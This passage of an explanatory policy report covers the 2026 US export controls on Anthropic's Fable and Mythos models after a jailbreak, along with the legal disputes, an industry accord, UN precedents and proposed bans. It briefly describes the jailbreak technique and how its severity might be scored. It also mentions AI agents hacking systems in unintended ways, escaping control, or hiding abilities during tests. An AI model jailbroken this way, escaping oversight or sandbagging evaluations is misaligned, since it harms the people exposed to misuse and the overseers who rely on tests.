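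Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. According to the letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

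### How serious the jailbreak was

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks gave the government's side on X. He said that the jailbreak opened the way to a cyberweapon and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read code and repair its flaws. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

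Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The company had an obvious interest in this result, and its statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code. But others agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On the public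 evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

Officials did not have that evidence on the Friday, and a small flaw in the safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic itself thought that someone eventually would. There was also no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily people can learn the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure.

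### The legal basis and its critics

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The department's export regulations also let it tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. These notices are called "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department sends them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

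The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be needed if the department already had that authority.

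The government might argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can copy the model's skills by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. For ordinary software, the regulations do not count giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the controlled source code from it. It is hard to see why copying a model, which is also laborious, should be treated differently.

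The order's breadth is also hard to reconcile with the regulation, which concerns a short list of countries, because the order also shut out Canadians and Britons. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, whether other public models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

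Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and considers its authority at least plausible. Weights are clearly a technology, and a model's answers might be one too if they contain what is needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. But neither reading fits the case well. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, but it would lock out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. A control on dangerous answers would justify a total ban only if the safeguards did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

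Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. A week later the government withdrew the order it was challenging, so a court may never decide whether the government has this power. The next company to get such a letter will probably do what Anthropic did and comply first. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a licensing regime in practice. Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any authority to create one, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

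### Which factor moved the government

Officials have given several reasons for the June order, and they do not all fit the timing.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An official said no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set | The underlying model was the same when officials allowed the launch and when they lifted the controls |
| Foreign users | Lutnick's letter gave foreign military intelligence as the ground | Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak |
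| The designer's conduct | Officials complained of a "lack of seriousness", and lifted the order in return for promises | OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the administration, also limited a release |
| Number | The order came three days after a restricted capability reached the general public in a guarded form | Anthropic was still the only holder |

The government was watching Anthropic because of its models' capability. The same official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the security agencies could prepare. But the government had known about the planned launch and had not objected. Its estimate of who could access the capability is what changed between Tuesday and Friday.

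Lutnick's letter is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Gizmodo noted that it mentioned only the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, not cybersecurity or Jassy's warning. The regulation requires such a finding, so Lutnick would have had to cite that risk whatever the real concern was. The earlier dispute over the South Korean company is better evidence that foreign access mattered, because it came before the jailbreak and had already led officials to consider export controls. Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

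Anthropic's conduct seems to have determined the form of the government's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The settlement fits this account, since Anthropic got its models back by adding a classifier and promising to cooperate, not by making the model less capable. Politics is hard to separate from conduct, however. Sacks denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Anthropic's own publicity may also have counted against it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition,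 "eventually a government takes you at your word".

In June there was still only one holder, but access widened from perhaps two hundred organisations to the general public, and any new user might find a jailbreak. Having a single holder also made the order possible, since a letter to that company was enough to shut down Fable 5.

### What happened with GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it first offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI wrote that this should not become the normal way to release a model, because it kept the best tools from users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

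OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France nine days earlier, while Amodei sat across the room. Officials would have had no reason to restrict OpenAI's model too if the June order had been meant only to punish Anthropic. Most likely, they wanted to limit access to any model this good at hacking, and their distrust of Anthropic led them to issue an order where they might otherwise have made a request. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that argued.

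Fortune (2026) reported that the leading companies agreed to the government's unpublished testing framework in early August. By then, the Hugging Face breach had created a different problem for officials.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor to check again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in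 unintended ways.

Each layer exists to catch failures in the one before it, which would have been useful to OpenAI in the summer, when staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The six signatories do not include Amazon, which publishes open-weight models, or any Chinese developer.

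Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force is chartered to review the risks of AI and how companies report breaches and hacks, then recommend improvements under existing legal powers. Trump described its purpose more broadly, saying it would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

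Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton oversees the agencies that assess the threat from AI and also heads a task force set up to keep America ahead in the technology. One person can do both jobs, but an assessment that called for slowing down would be awkward for the head of that task force.

| Measure | What it obliges anyone to do | What had followed by December 2026 |
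|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access | Withdrawn on 30 June, with Anthropic's promises to cooperate still standing |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Nothing in law, since OpenAI agreed to a request | OpenAI released a stronger model, Astra, in September |
| Accord of 29 September | Nothing in law, but six companies promised controls and outside audits | Officials met the signatories on 3 December |
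| Super Intelligence Force | The members must report within 120 days, and companies need do nothing | The report is due around the start of February 2027 |

The order was the only one of these measures with legal force, and it lasted 18 days. Restricted access has lasted longer. When Anthropic began selling Fable 5.1 to the public in September, it still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

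The measures also respond to different fears. The June order addressed hostile people misusing a model, the accord's clause on unintended hacking covers agents that attack without being told to, and the Force is mainly meant to keep the country ahead of China. Within four months, the same administration had acted on three of the four views of the danger without saying which it thought most serious.

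### When a threat counts as international

The United States took all four measures, although the June order cut off users around the world, including those in allied countries whose help Washington would want in a crisis. One government can respond to a danger that crosses borders without giving any other government a say. Under international law, the United Nations Security Council has the clearest authority to make a danger every state's concern.

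Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It must make such a finding before it can order sanctions or the interruption of trade and communications under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can also make the finding without taking further action, or only recommend action.

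The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council decides case by case, and it can find a threat where nobody intended harm. In 2014 it determined that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. An AI system that had spread beyond anyone's control could qualify in the same way, and the Council would not have to prove what the designer, the user or the system itself was trying to do.

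The limit on UN Security Council action is political, because a substantive decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so the two states most likely to be the subject of a finding can each block it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts on a threat to the peace. The Council therefore could not act against an American or Chinese laboratory if that laboratory's government objected, though it could probably act against a rogue system that alarmed both governments equally, or against a small state that sheltered criminals.

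### The precedent of Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the Council dealt with a danger that came from many possible holders. Investigators had recently exposed the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology abroad, and governments feared that terrorists would be among the next customers. In Resolution 1540 the Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to international peace and security. It then imposed duties on every state:

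- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them
- account for and secure related materials, and control their export

The Council treated the spread of a capability to private groups as the threat, without naming an enemy state or a particular plot, and made each government responsible for what happened on its own territory. Some states objected that the Council was legislating for the whole world, which is normally done through treaties that each state can decline to sign. But the vote was unanimous, and the process took months, when a treaty might have taken a decade.

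A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 might require every state to stop private groups from using models to build weapons of mass destruction, and to secure the weights of the most dangerous models. Resolution 1540 may already require part of this, because it covers technology on a state's own control lists that could be used to design or produce such weapons. A government that listed the weights of a model skilled at designing pathogens would arguably have to control their export.

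The comparison has limits. Almost nobody has a legitimate use for a nerve agent, whereas a hospital and a criminal may want the same AI model. The five permanent members also had nothing to lose in 2004, because the resolution did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. They would accept similar rules on AI more readily if those rules bound terrorists and small firms but not their own national champions. Enforcement has always been the resolution's main weakness. A committee reviews states' reports and arranges help for poorer states, but it has no inspectors with a right of entry and cannot punish a state that does little.

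### What Council members have said about AI

The UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair, and its members disagreed about whether the subject belonged there. Britain wanted the widest possible coalition because the technology would affect every country. China supported a central role for the UN and said that people must be able to stop AI systems at critical moments. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place and preferred that experts discuss the subject elsewhere. Jack Clark, who spoke for the industry, warned against leaving the development of AI to private companies alone.

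The American position had hardened by the UN Security Council's debate of September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. None of the Council's formal debates from 2023 to 2025 led to a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter or a resolution on AI as a threat. The events of 2026 gave members better reasons to consider such a step, but Australia treated the intrusion into its Medicare portal as a matter for OpenAI and Australian law.

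### Talks between the United States and China

Because the United States and China can each veto a finding by the UN Security Council, an understanding between them would matter more than any debate there. They have reached a narrow one. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to it, because neither wanted to let a machine make that decision.

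Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. The *Qiushi* essay on losing control of AI appeared in November, after this public refusal. Officials may still talk at lower levels, and a president can change course quickly.

### The case for acting together and the case against

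*Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* argues for treaties. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote the essay when OpenAI's o1 model was new. He argues that a system that escapes human control could come from any country, because a laboratory anywhere may cut corners in a race. A government that regulates only its own companies therefore remains exposed to mistakes made elsewhere. A treaty might also reassure a nuclear-armed government that feared losing the race and might otherwise do something desperate to stay in power. Bengio would go as far as creating a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under joint governance, so that no single company or state controlled the most powerful systems.

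Bengio also says the main difficulty is verification. Nuclear treaties became possible because each side could check what the other was doing, but no reliable way to do this exists for AI, and software is easy to hide. Bengio hopes to build the checks into chips, but that technology would take years to develop and install, so governments would have to start on it well before they agreed on a treaty.

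Distrust makes the problem worse, as the *Global Times* showed in its reply to Amodei's proposal. The United States also believes it is ahead, so it would lose more from a joint pause. Critics of the June order made a similar point about acting alone. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that anything that stops American development will leave the country behind, because criminals do not care about export rules.

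How much verification a state needs depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose two equally powerful states each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers here are invented. If one state races alone, it gains a lead worth 20 units and the other loses 20. If racing ends in disaster, both lose 1,000. The table assumes that racing is a fifth more dangerous when both states do it than when only one does.

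| Chance of disaster if one races | Chance if both race | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | It races even if it is certain |
| 2.5% | 3% | More than 75% |
| 5% | 6% | More than 25% |

In the middle row, a state that races against a paused rival gains 20 but has an expected loss of 25, so it does better to pause. If the rival is racing, the state loses 45 by pausing (the same 25 plus the lost lead) but only 30 by racing. Each state wants to do what the other does, so inspections are valuable because they show whether the other is racing or has paused. In the top row, inspections change nothing because both states would rather race.

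Much of the disagreement between Trump and Amodei follows this pattern. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which puts him in the top row or above it, and better verification would not persuade someone with that view to negotiate. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 5% would accept quite poor inspections. New evidence about the danger might therefore do more to encourage cooperation than new inspection technology, provided that both governments believe it.

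Governments can take some joint steps with little trust in each other. A hotline for AI accidents, or an agreement to warn each other when an AI agent escapes, gives neither side a lead, and a state that broke the agreement would gain little. The case against joint action is strongest for a general pause, because that is where a state could gain the most by cheating.

### A ban triggered by capability alone

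In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November report in the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In a speech to the Senate in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to *Newsweek*.

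This bill would treat a well-meaning developer the same as a hostile one. In terms of Singer's formula, it assumes that intent is always at its maximum, so only capability matters. One can defend that choice on the grounds that if a superintelligence could escape its makers, their good intentions would protect nobody. A rule based on capability would also leave less room for the favouritism that critics saw in June, when Anthropic got Fable 5 back by promising to cooperate with officials. A ban would prevent companies from negotiating exemptions and stop a president from singling out one that had annoyed the White House.

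The bill depends on measuring superintelligence, but nobody can test for that before it exists, so the bill lists precursor traits. A list broad enough to give warning may also catch ordinary products, and *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower list would interfere less with ordinary products but might miss a dangerous model, especially if the model hid its abilities during tests.

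An American ban would also bind only the United States. It corresponds to the case in the table above where a state pauses without knowing what its rival will do. That makes sense only if the state trusts its rival or thinks the race is very dangerous. Supporters can answer that the United States has the most advanced laboratories, so stopping them would remove the nearest danger and leave more time to negotiate. That argument holds as long as Chinese laboratories stay behind, but the best are only months behind.

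In November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would apply to what a company does, so inspectors could look for violations in its computing records without first deciding how intelligent a model is. But AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so Congress would have to say how much of the work people must still do.
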